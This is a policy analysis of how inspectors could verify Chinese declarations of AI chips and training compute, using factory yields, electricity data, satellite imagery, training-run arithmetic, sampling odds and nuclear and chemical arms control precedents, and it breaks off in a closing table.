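A factory that processed 10,000 wafers and reported a 40% yield when the true figure was 50% could hide 70,000 chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, so 10,000 would take about a week. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, and together the hidden chips could pass California's threshold in 90 days. Inspectors would therefore need to count working chips after testing and account for the rejects.

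Counting memory is another possible check on a declared inventory. Epoch AI calculates Huawei's 2026 output from its memory supplies, because a shortage of the fast memory used in most AI chips limits production more than the supply of processors does. But half of the 1.5 million chips in that forecast use slower, more widely available memory, so counting only fast memory would miss them.

Inspectors at SMIC would also have missed processors made abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, shipped an estimated 2 million or more to Huawei's shell companies after US controls took effect, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei also stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

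Workers at packaging plants join the processors and memory into finished chips. Inspectors at every plant could record each chip's serial number from the day an agreement began, but they would have no record of earlier production. If the estimates are right, that production will amount to at least 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

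## Check declared energy use and training runs

An inspector who knows how much power a building draws can estimate how many chips are running inside it. The estimate includes chips that left the factory before anyone recorded their serial numbers, because they also use electricity.

### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute sizes AI data centres, converts chips to power in two steps:

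power of computing equipment = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

peak power of the site = power of computing equipment × 1.2 to 1.4

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. The factor of 1.14 accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. The last factor accounts for cooling and electrical losses, and Epoch sets it at 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

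Take the 375,000 H100-equivalents that would go missing in an omission the size of the one in China's coal data. Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip:

- Computing equipment: 375,000 × 1.275 kilowatts × 1.14 ≈ 545 megawatts.
- Whole site at its peak: about 650 to 760 megawatts.
- Average draw, assuming 70% of the peak: about 500 megawatts.
- Use in a year: 500 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.4 terawatt-hours.

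Chinese chips need more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 needs 1.45 kilowatts on the same basis. Epoch's projection for another building, which should open in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, implies 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

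| Chips | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Computing equipment for 375,000 | Use in a year | Share of China's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 | 545 MW | 4.4 TWh | 0.04% |
| Huawei, Horinger today | 2.1 | 790 MW | 6.3 TWh | 0.06% |
| Huawei, planned building | 3.6 | 1,350 MW | 11 TWh | 0.1% |

A hidden stock of Huawei chips would therefore be easier to notice than the same capacity in H100s. But an analyst estimating capacity from power use has to know which chips the site contains. A hundred megawatts of computing equipment could amount to 69,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, 48,000 if they are the kind now at Horinger, or 28,000 if they are the newer ones.

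### What national electricity figures can't show

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to China Information News (2026). The 4.4 terawatt-hours in the example are less than one large aluminium smelter uses and under 1% of the growth in China's demand that year.

The figures for data centres alone are not much better for this purpose. Liao (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports that the National Energy Administration said computing centres used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the total. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* puts the share at 1.2%, or about 124 terawatt-hours. The gap between the two is ten times what the missing H100s would use. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives a range of about 100 to 200 terawatt-hours for the same year.

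Even a single news story can give two different totals for the same year. In Caixin's *AI Boom Puts Pressure on China’s Power Grid* (2025), a caption gives 140 terawatt-hours for 2024, but the text says that an analyst's forecast of 400 for 2035 is around four times the 2024 level, which implies about 100. The problem isn't limited to China. In *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers*, Wang, Han and Wei (2026) found global estimates ranging from 196 to 1,200 terawatt-hours.

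The national electricity figure is a weak check on a chip declaration. By a rough calculation, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents in China's official total for the end of 2025 would use about 27 terawatt-hours a year at Horinger's efficiency. If the true number of chips were double that, the extra electricity would still be less than the difference between Rystad's figure and the energy administration's.

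Missing chips would be easier to detect in provincial data. SMM's *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026) reports that computing centres, which the province's grid company counts separately, used 1.529 terawatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026. If all 375,000 missing H100s were in Zhejiang, they would add about 1.1 terawatt-hours a quarter, or 70%. That increase would be obvious unless the grid company misclassified the customer by mistake or officials moved the consumption into another category, as in Fuzhou.

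Ireland's Central Statistics Office produces a better statistic because it uses metered consumption. Its total for data centres in 2025 was 7.66 terawatt-hours, or 23% of all metered electricity. Another 4.4 terawatt-hours would stand out, but mainly because Ireland is small. If AI chips were hidden in a factory, the electricity they used would still be counted as the factory's.

### The 2026 energy inspections

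Site-level records are more promising, and China is collecting more of them. In May 2026 MIIT added computing facilities to its annual industrial energy inspections, alongside steel, cement and other heavy industries. China Electronics News (2026) reports that provinces should in principle inspect every firm in these industries during 2026 and 2027.

The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) names 17 computing facilities for priority inspection and another 94 with more than 800 standard racks. Each had to assess itself against the energy standards and submit its report by 11 September. The commission would then read the reports and choose which sites to visit.

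The size threshold of 800 racks is low. Chinese statisticians count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so 800 racks come to 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,400 H100s. A foreign government would struggle to find a building that small. The same notice also covers SMIC's factory in Shanghai, and an inspector could use the factory's electricity use to roughly check how many wafers it processed.

The inspections test efficiency, and they start with data that operators report themselves. The commission warns firms not to conceal or invent data, but it relies on that data to decide where to inspect. Sites that aren't on the list don't have to file a report.

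The incentives would also reverse under a cap. Operators today gain from overstating the share of electricity that goes to computers rather than cooling, because a high share makes a data centre look efficient. An operator with chips to hide would want to understate it. Returns from before an agreement could therefore be useful, like old subsidy claims, because they show how much computing equipment the operator once said it was powering.

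An electricity meter at a known site puts an upper limit on how much work its chips did. It is harder to tell whether the declared jobs explain all the electricity, because an inspector has to know how much each job should have needed. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. A chip also draws about the same power whether it is training a forbidden model or a permitted one.

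Grid connections are a cruder check, but harder to disguise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The local electricity utility published the capacity of two substations there, about 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the second in satellite images, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced a matching figure. In China, state-owned grid companies hold the equivalent records, so a foreign inspector would get them only with Beijing's consent.

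### What satellites find and miss

Satellite monitoring does not require such consent. Analysts at Epoch look around large buildings for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in China is often inside its own building. They then estimate power from the number and size of the cooling units.

Satellite images also helped show when each building at Horinger started up. In March 2026, one new building had its cooling towers, but there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, cars were parked outside and the fans were turning, which leaves coloured streaks in satellite images. In August, another building started up, and Epoch AI raised its estimate for the site from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

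Epoch's work is impressive, but it relies on Chinese sources more than it appears to. Epoch estimates how many chips a building holds by multiplying the building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy rate for the area, about 76%. If local authorities had inflated that rate, Epoch's total would be too high as well.

The margin of error is also wide for a treaty. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At Horinger, the top of that range would allow for another 32,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the number a developer would need to pass California's threshold in 90 days. Some errors are larger. Epoch once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

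Finding an unknown site is a different task from measuring a known one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test was small, and the classifier's success on larger data centres doesn't show how many ordinary factories it would flag by mistake.

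The cut-off is mostly due to cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s may occupy only 2,000 square metres but needs a cooling plant that would normally serve a much larger building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The 375,000 missing H100s would be very hard to hide in one place because together they would draw about 700 megawatts. Spread over 100 buildings, they would draw about 7 megawatts in each, below the size at which the classifier worked. Each building would hold 3,750 chips, still enough to exceed the EU's threshold in 90 days.

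Those figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Some companies hide their cooling unintentionally. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch's database is a fair measure of how much open sources can reveal. On 3 December 2026, the institute estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%). Its coverage of China is much thinner. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which draws on the database, counts three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of what researchers can verify from public sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but they don't publish their results.

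Satellite images are most reliable for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data centre in Ajman was complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are much better for following a known building site than for finding new data centres or monitoring finished ones.

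Thermal images could help with the last of these. Data centres run day and night, so Scher and Thiergart expect their temperature to vary less than that of other buildings. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Texas, with each pixel covering 3.5 metres, and said that it revealed activity in near real time. SatVu sells such images, so an independent test would be welcome. Heat alone also isn't enough to tell a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster.

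An image also cannot show what AI chips are used for. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. It intends to use them to answer users and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). The chips would amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. If DeepSeek used them for training instead, it could train a model past California's threshold in about five weeks, and the building would look the same from above.

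### The arithmetic of a training run

To check what the chips did, an inspector needs the operator's account of its training runs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers it learns during training. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations in all:

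training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The phrase "used per token" matters because many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network.

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives enough detail to try this. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same FP16 speed but slower connections between chips.

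- Compute the model needed: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Most the chips could have done: 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Utilisation: 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33%.

That is plausible, since Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model the same year. An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 600% and might accuse DeepSeek of hiding most of its chips.

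However, the test could still miss a lot of undeclared computation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chips are twice as fast, so utilisation measured against that speed was only 17%. Even in FP16 terms, if inspectors had confirmed the chip-hours but the chips had really run at 45% utilisation, the unexplained 12 percentage points would amount to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to train a second model above the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

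A more basic weakness is that DeepSeek supplied all the numbers. If it had halved both the token count and the chip-hours it reported, the calculated utilisation would still have been 33%. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but nobody can determine the number of training tokens from the model itself. Checking the chip-hours requires outside evidence, such as power-meter readings. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip plus cooling, the run would have used about 5 gigawatt-hours.

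### The $5.6 million dispute

DeepSeek also estimated that the run cost $5.576 million, by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 each. Many people took this to be the cost of developing the model, and in January 2025 the idea that a Chinese company had matched American laboratories for so little helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day.

The report said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, whereas the V3 run used 2,048.

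Both numbers could be right, since they measure different things. If an agreement limited the size of any single run, DeepSeek's way of counting would be reasonable, at least if the experiments were small. If it limited a developer's total computing, the same report would leave out most of the relevant computing. Negotiators would have to specify whether failed runs and experiments count, because a developer could otherwise relabel a run as research to avoid counting it.

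### What Chinese developers disclose

DeepSeek's V3 report was unusually detailed, and the company published similar details about its reasoning model R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. It reported using about 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, at a cost of $294,000 beyond the cost of V3, and acknowledged using older Nvidia A100s in preparatory work.

Other developers published less about their hardware. In 2025 Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2 model uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba reported 22 billion parameters per token and 36 trillion tokens for its largest open Qwen3 model, which implies 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither company gave the total chip-hours, so outsiders can estimate the compute but can't compare it with what the chips could have done.

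Alibaba disclosed still less about Qwen3-Max, which it released that September without publishing the model. It said the model had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it used per token. The run would have taken 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 billion parameters per token and 2.2 × 10^25 at 100 billion, so it could have been below or above the EU's threshold.

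The rule also covers less of the computing than it used to. Developers increasingly improve a model after its main training by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. Much of the computing in this later stage goes into generating the attempts, which the token count for the main run does not include. In December 2025 DeepSeek said that this stage of its V3.2 model had used more than 10% as much computing as the main training. That ratio is useful, but it does not give an amount that anyone could check against metered electricity use.

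By 2026, some of the more specific information came from leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems. It also examines a claim by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. To work out how much computing that run took, an analyst would also need either the number of parameters used per token and the number of tokens, or the chips' running time and average utilization.

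Reporting about hardware seems to have become sparser since V3, with the R1 article as the main exception. Developers may have reasons for this other than hiding a dangerous run. Chip-hours help competitors estimate costs, and a Chinese company that names its Nvidia chips invites questions about how it got them. American developers often disclose no more. But voluntary reports are evidently a poor basis for an agreement, which would have to require the active parameters, tokens, chip-hours and chip model for every run above a certain size.

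Inspectors could then compare the entries with each other and with the site's electricity use, and re-run part of the work. These checks are possible only if somebody has reported the run. V3 exceeded the draft treaty's limit by a factor of three, yet its 2,048 chips would have drawn only about 4 megawatts for eight weeks. In a satellite image, the building could have passed for an ordinary office or workshop. On a declared campus drawing 500 megawatts, the run would have added less than 1% to the meter reading. If DeepSeek had kept the model to itself and published nothing, inspectors would have had no parameters, tokens or chip-hours to check.

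## Design checks that still work if the declaration is false

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 that checking what a state reports reveals little about what it leaves out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings near those they had been visiting.

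The IAEA now checks separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete, a distinction set out in its training slides. Inspectors have "the right and the obligation" to check both in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to a 2013 IAEA paper. Almost every state without nuclear weapons has such an agreement.

Correctness is easier to check. Inspectors measure the declared material, compare the results with the operator's books, and rely on containment and surveillance between visits, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Completeness takes much longer to establish. By 2024, 137 of these states had also accepted a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 it could reach that conclusion only for the declared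 material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The protocol dates from 1997, so a new inspectorate for AI chips should not expect to establish completeness in its first few years.

### Why collect a declaration that nobody believes

A declaration is useful even if nobody believes it, because inspectors can compare later evidence with it. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors found plutonium from several batches in the samples they took. They couldn't tell how much North Korea had, but they knew its account was false, and the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. Without the declaration, the samples would have shown only that North Korea had some plutonium.

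Arms control treaties often begin with a baseline of this kind. The naval powers exchanged lists of their capital ships in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, cites both as precedents for a register of AI chips.

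A detailed declaration is easier to contradict than a vague one. If China declared only a national total of 2,185 EFLOPS, an inspector who found 500 chips in a university basement could prove nothing, because the total might include them. If it declared serial numbers and addresses, the inspector could check whether the chips were listed. A government that was hiding chips would also have to keep its stock, production, import and electricity figures consistent in every new declaration.

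### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart don't assume that a state's declaration is truthful, and they plan for an opponent that might spend billions of dollars to evade detection. Their simplest scheme needs no new technology. Each state reports the locations of its AI data centres and keeps a register of the chips in them. Inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is there and leave cameras behind.

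For chips that already exist, this scheme depends on the state's own list, and a site missing from the list gets no cameras. New chips are easier to track. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and an inspector at the plant can record each chip before its owner reports anything. If chips last six years, as CAICT once assumed, counted chips would take about six years to replace China's uncounted stock. Inspectors would also need China's permission to enter its chip factories.

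A more ambitious version would have chips report their location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, since anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that secure versions of such chips were at least two years away and that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building such controls into chips and expected the controls to take another two to five years.

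States would also need a reason to let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes allowing only countries that accept inspection to import advanced chips. This would have given the United States more leverage over China a few years ago than it would now, because imports make up a shrinking share of China's chips.

### Six layers and the weakest one

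Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the operator do the computing it declared, as it described it?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

They propose six methods, which they call layers, for answering all four. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

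A state that wants to cheat will look for the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would detect a false report of computing 90% of the time, a secret job in a declared building 80% of the time and a secret building 20% of the time. The state would choose the secret building, so the real chance of detection is 20%, and better power meters would not raise it.

The technical layers depend heavily on what operators declare. In one check, the operator saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and inspectors choose a random interval and repeat the declared computation from one snapshot to the next. If the result doesn't roughly match the later snapshot, the declaration is false. This should expose an operator that reported only half its training data and half its chip-hours, because the declared data would not be enough to get the model from the first snapshot to the last. But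 inspectors can't re-run a job that nobody reported. An operator might also fabricate snapshots to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues say more checks are needed to catch this.

None of the technical layers is ready. Security features in current chips have a poor record, and if those in 4 million H100s proved faulty, replacing the chips would cost about $120 billion. External devices could be fitted to existing chips, but inspectors might need millions of these devices, and some methods for interpreting their readings don't exist yet.

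Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost at once, and intelligence agencies are already at work. These layers also depend least on the declaration, since an engineer who helped build a secret data centre knows about it whether or not Beijing has reported it. Baker and colleagues count 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a large project has many potential witnesses. But a secret project could use a small, carefully chosen team, and may need fewer people as AI does more of the engineering. Few engineers in China would risk reporting hidden chips to foreigners, given what happened to the economist Gao Shanwen. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers are.

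### Inspectors on site

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared building. Within 120 days, each state would hand over a register of the type, location and serial number of every chip in these groups. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

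Several clauses would close reporting loopholes seen in China's official statistics. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors have certified its destruction, so an operator couldn't falsely report chips as scrapped. Computation is counted in FP16-equivalent operations or actual operations, whichever is higher, so changing the number format can't reduce a training run's counted size. Chip factories that inspectors can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

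Inspectors would monitor the declared buildings continuously, for example by using cameras, measuring power and re-running declared jobs. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This moves the burden of proof to the operator from the inspector, who carries it in an ordinary inspection.

Outside the declared buildings, the draft is weaker. It sets deadlines for finding chips, starting with the largest groups, and they closely match the time each group would need to exceed the limit on training:

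| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for finding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full FP16 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and electricity records as very useful for finding groups of 10,000 chips or more. For groups of 100, they consider neither useful and rely instead on sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. The methods that need the least help from China would therefore miss many of the groups that matter under this treaty.

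The draft allows *challenge inspections*, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites that a state may not have declared. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

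Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong right to inspect may go unused when making an accusation is politically risky.

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist and that many of their numbers are guesses. They also expect a purely voluntary register to fail, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips.

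### The odds of finding a false site

Inspectors can't visit every data centre every month, but a random choice gives them a known chance of finding a false declaration. Suppose China declares 500 sites and 5 of the declarations are false. If inspectors visit 50 sites, the chance that they miss all 5 is:

450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498 × 447/497 × 446/496 ≈ 0.59

They therefore have about a 41% chance of finding at least one. The table gives this chance for larger samples and for a state that puts all its false entries at a single site.

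| Sites visited | Chance of finding one if 5 are false | Chance if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41% | 10% |
| 200 | 92% | 40% |
| 450 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A state that can choose how to cheat would therefore use one large site. Inspectors could respond by always visiting the largest sites and sampling the rest. They could also draw a new sample of 50 every quarter. If the same 5 declarations stayed false, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one within a year.

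These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a false declaration when they visit the site. If they recognise one only half the time, the chance of success with 50 visits falls from 41% to 23%.

Inspectors who pick serial numbers from the register and look for those chips will discover any that are missing, which is the right test when operators gain from declaring too many. Under a cap, operators gain from declaring too few, and every registered chip could be in place while thousands of unregistered ones run in the next room. Inspectors should then pick racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the register. If 5% of the racks contain unregistered chips, checking 60 racks gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one such rack.

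The second test requires that inspectors can reach every rack. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms.

Sampling declared sites can't reveal an undeclared one. If China declared 500 sites accurately and left out a 501st with 32,500 H100s, enough to pass California's training-compute threshold in 90 days, inspectors could visit all 500 and find nothing wrong.

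Searching at random for undeclared sites would not work either. Suppose 5 data centres are hidden among 2,000 industrial buildings with enough power. Twenty challenge inspections, a full year's allowance under the draft treaty, would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one. If intelligence or a whistleblower could identify buildings that each had a one-in-ten chance of hiding chips, 20 inspections of those buildings would have an 88% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that points to particular buildings helps far more than extra inspectors.

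### China's declarations to other governments

Beijing itself makes arms control declarations to foreign governments, so they should be a better guide than domestic statistics to how China would report its chips. But there are few of them, and outsiders have fully tested even fewer.

China's nuclear declarations have never been tested for completeness. As one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states, China doesn't have to declare all its nuclear material. It volunteers some civilian facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA's conclusion for 2024 covered only selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have similar arrangements.

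The clearest failure is in China's reporting of civilian plutonium. Under guidelines from 1998, China agreed to publish its holdings every year. It first reported a stock for the end of 2010, of 13.8 kilograms, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. Its last report, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), listed 40.9 kilograms at the end of 2016. By 2 March 2026, China had not submitted any of the next eight annual reports, according to the panel's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

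The amounts of plutonium China reported were tiny compared with Britain's stock of about 141 tonnes. But China stopped reporting when the figure was becoming more important. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, notes that China had begun expanding its capacity to produce plutonium shortly before. The foundation estimates that if China ignored the political risks, plutonium from its civilian plants could supply about 100 warheads a year in the 2020s.

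SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found that Britain and the United States had also not filed their reports for 2023 by March 2025. A delay of some months is different from China's eight years without reporting, but neither broke a binding rule. Nobody has shown that any figure China did report was false. It withheld the later figures, and foreign governments could not compel it to resume reporting.

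China has a better record where reporting is compulsory. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires annual declarations from every member (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026), and the OPCW inspects members for compliance. In 1997 China declared that it had once had a small chemical weapons programme and had dismantled it. OPCW inspectors have since made several hundred visits to Chinese sites, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs praises the treaty's "stringent verification regime" in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

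The US government is less satisfied. As a condition of US ratification of the convention, the State Department must report on compliance every year, in documents such as the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* says that in one of its compliance reports, the department could not reach a conclusion about China because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses. That doubt concerns the purpose of the research and doesn't show that China's declarations contain false figures.

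The US State Department says that China worked on offensive biological weapons until 1987 and never disclosed the full extent of the programme (The Washington Times, 2022). In its 2025 report, the department added that nobody had ever verified the end of the programme (The Washington Times, 2025). China denies that it ever had an offensive programme. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the dispute has continued for decades without a way to settle it.

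In 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from stations that detect nuclear tests, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. The organisation that runs the network said at the time that transmissions had been interrupted in 2018 but resumed in August 2019. The test ban treaty had not entered into force, so China had no binding duty to send the data. Still, an interruption of a year or more in compute monitoring would be long enough to hide several training runs.

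These cases are closer to a chip declaration than GDP or coal, but they are weaker evidence in one respect. The coal revision put the error at 17%, whereas nobody outside China knows how much plutonium it has accumulated since 2016, and many of the accusations come from a rival government that has not published all its evidence. The record suggests that Beijing reports more reliably when legally required to and may stop a voluntary series once the numbers become sensitive, but it doesn't establish that Beijing invents figures.

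### Objections in Beijing and Washington

China has long suspected that foreign inspectors would spy. When it signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification rights, including espionage. The suspicion has some basis, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping.

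In 1993 the United States falsely claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port. Inspectors found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologise. A Chinese official who received an American request to inspect a warehouse in Guizhou would probably think of the *Yinhe*.

A list of data centres could also help an attacker choose targets. Li (2025), China's ambassador to the IAEA, condemned Israel and the United States in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)* for attacking Iranian nuclear facilities that were under the agency's safeguards. The draft treaty gives Beijing more reason to worry, because it would allow military action against AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in known places,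 where they are easier to disable. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. But both could retaliate with the weapons at those bases, and data centres offer no comparable protection.

Smuggled chips create a problem that nuclear treaties don't have. If China registered them by serial number, Nvidia could look up who bought them, and American prosecutors could trace the smugglers. To keep operators from leaving these chips off the register, the United States could promise not to use the first register for prosecutions, though it would then be forgiving crimes it has spent years pursuing.

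American objections are similar. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate barred inspectors from taking samples to laboratories abroad. American AI companies would also resist letting Chinese officials near computers that hold their most valuable models. They probably have more to lose from a leak than Chinese companies do, since the strongest public models are American.

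Baker and colleagues suggest ways to limit what inspectors can learn. Both countries would use monitoring devices of the same simple design, and each could take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. Tests on sensitive models could run on computers that the inspecting side supplies and the host guards. The host would control everything that left the room, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail". These precautions would reduce the risk of espionage, but few have been tried against a determined intelligence service.

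Inspection would be easier for China to accept if the United States had the same duties. In its statement to the OPCW, China (2026) put sovereign equality first among its principles and called for arms control that is "fair, cooperative, balanced and effective". The phrase comes from the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). If the United States wanted inspectors in Guizhou, it would have to accept Chinese inspectors in Texas and compile a national register, which it doesn't have. Washington would probably demand less intrusive checks once it had to undergo them itself.

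Equal duties would also make the results easier to interpret. If American operators reported in good faith and inspectors still found 3% of their chips missing from the register, a 3% gap in China would be weak evidence of cheating, but a 15% gap would need an explanation. Without the American figure, negotiators would have to guess how many honest mistakes to expect.

The same rules would not give both sides the same information. American companies publish accounts, and journalists and courts can expose a false report, while a Chinese engineer who exposed one would take a much greater risk. To compensate, the draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum. It also allows less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, which both governments would welcome. But a state could use such a site to hide a training run, so the exemption would weaken the checks most at the sites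 where trust between Beijing and Washington is lowest.

### Minimum checks for each declared item

The table lists the least outside evidence that an analyst should want before relying on each part of a Chinese declaration.

| Declared item | Likely fault | Minimum outside check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI data centres | A site is missing, with or without Beijing's knowledge | Factory and trade records, satellite searches, and a right to visit undeclared sites that China can't veto | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
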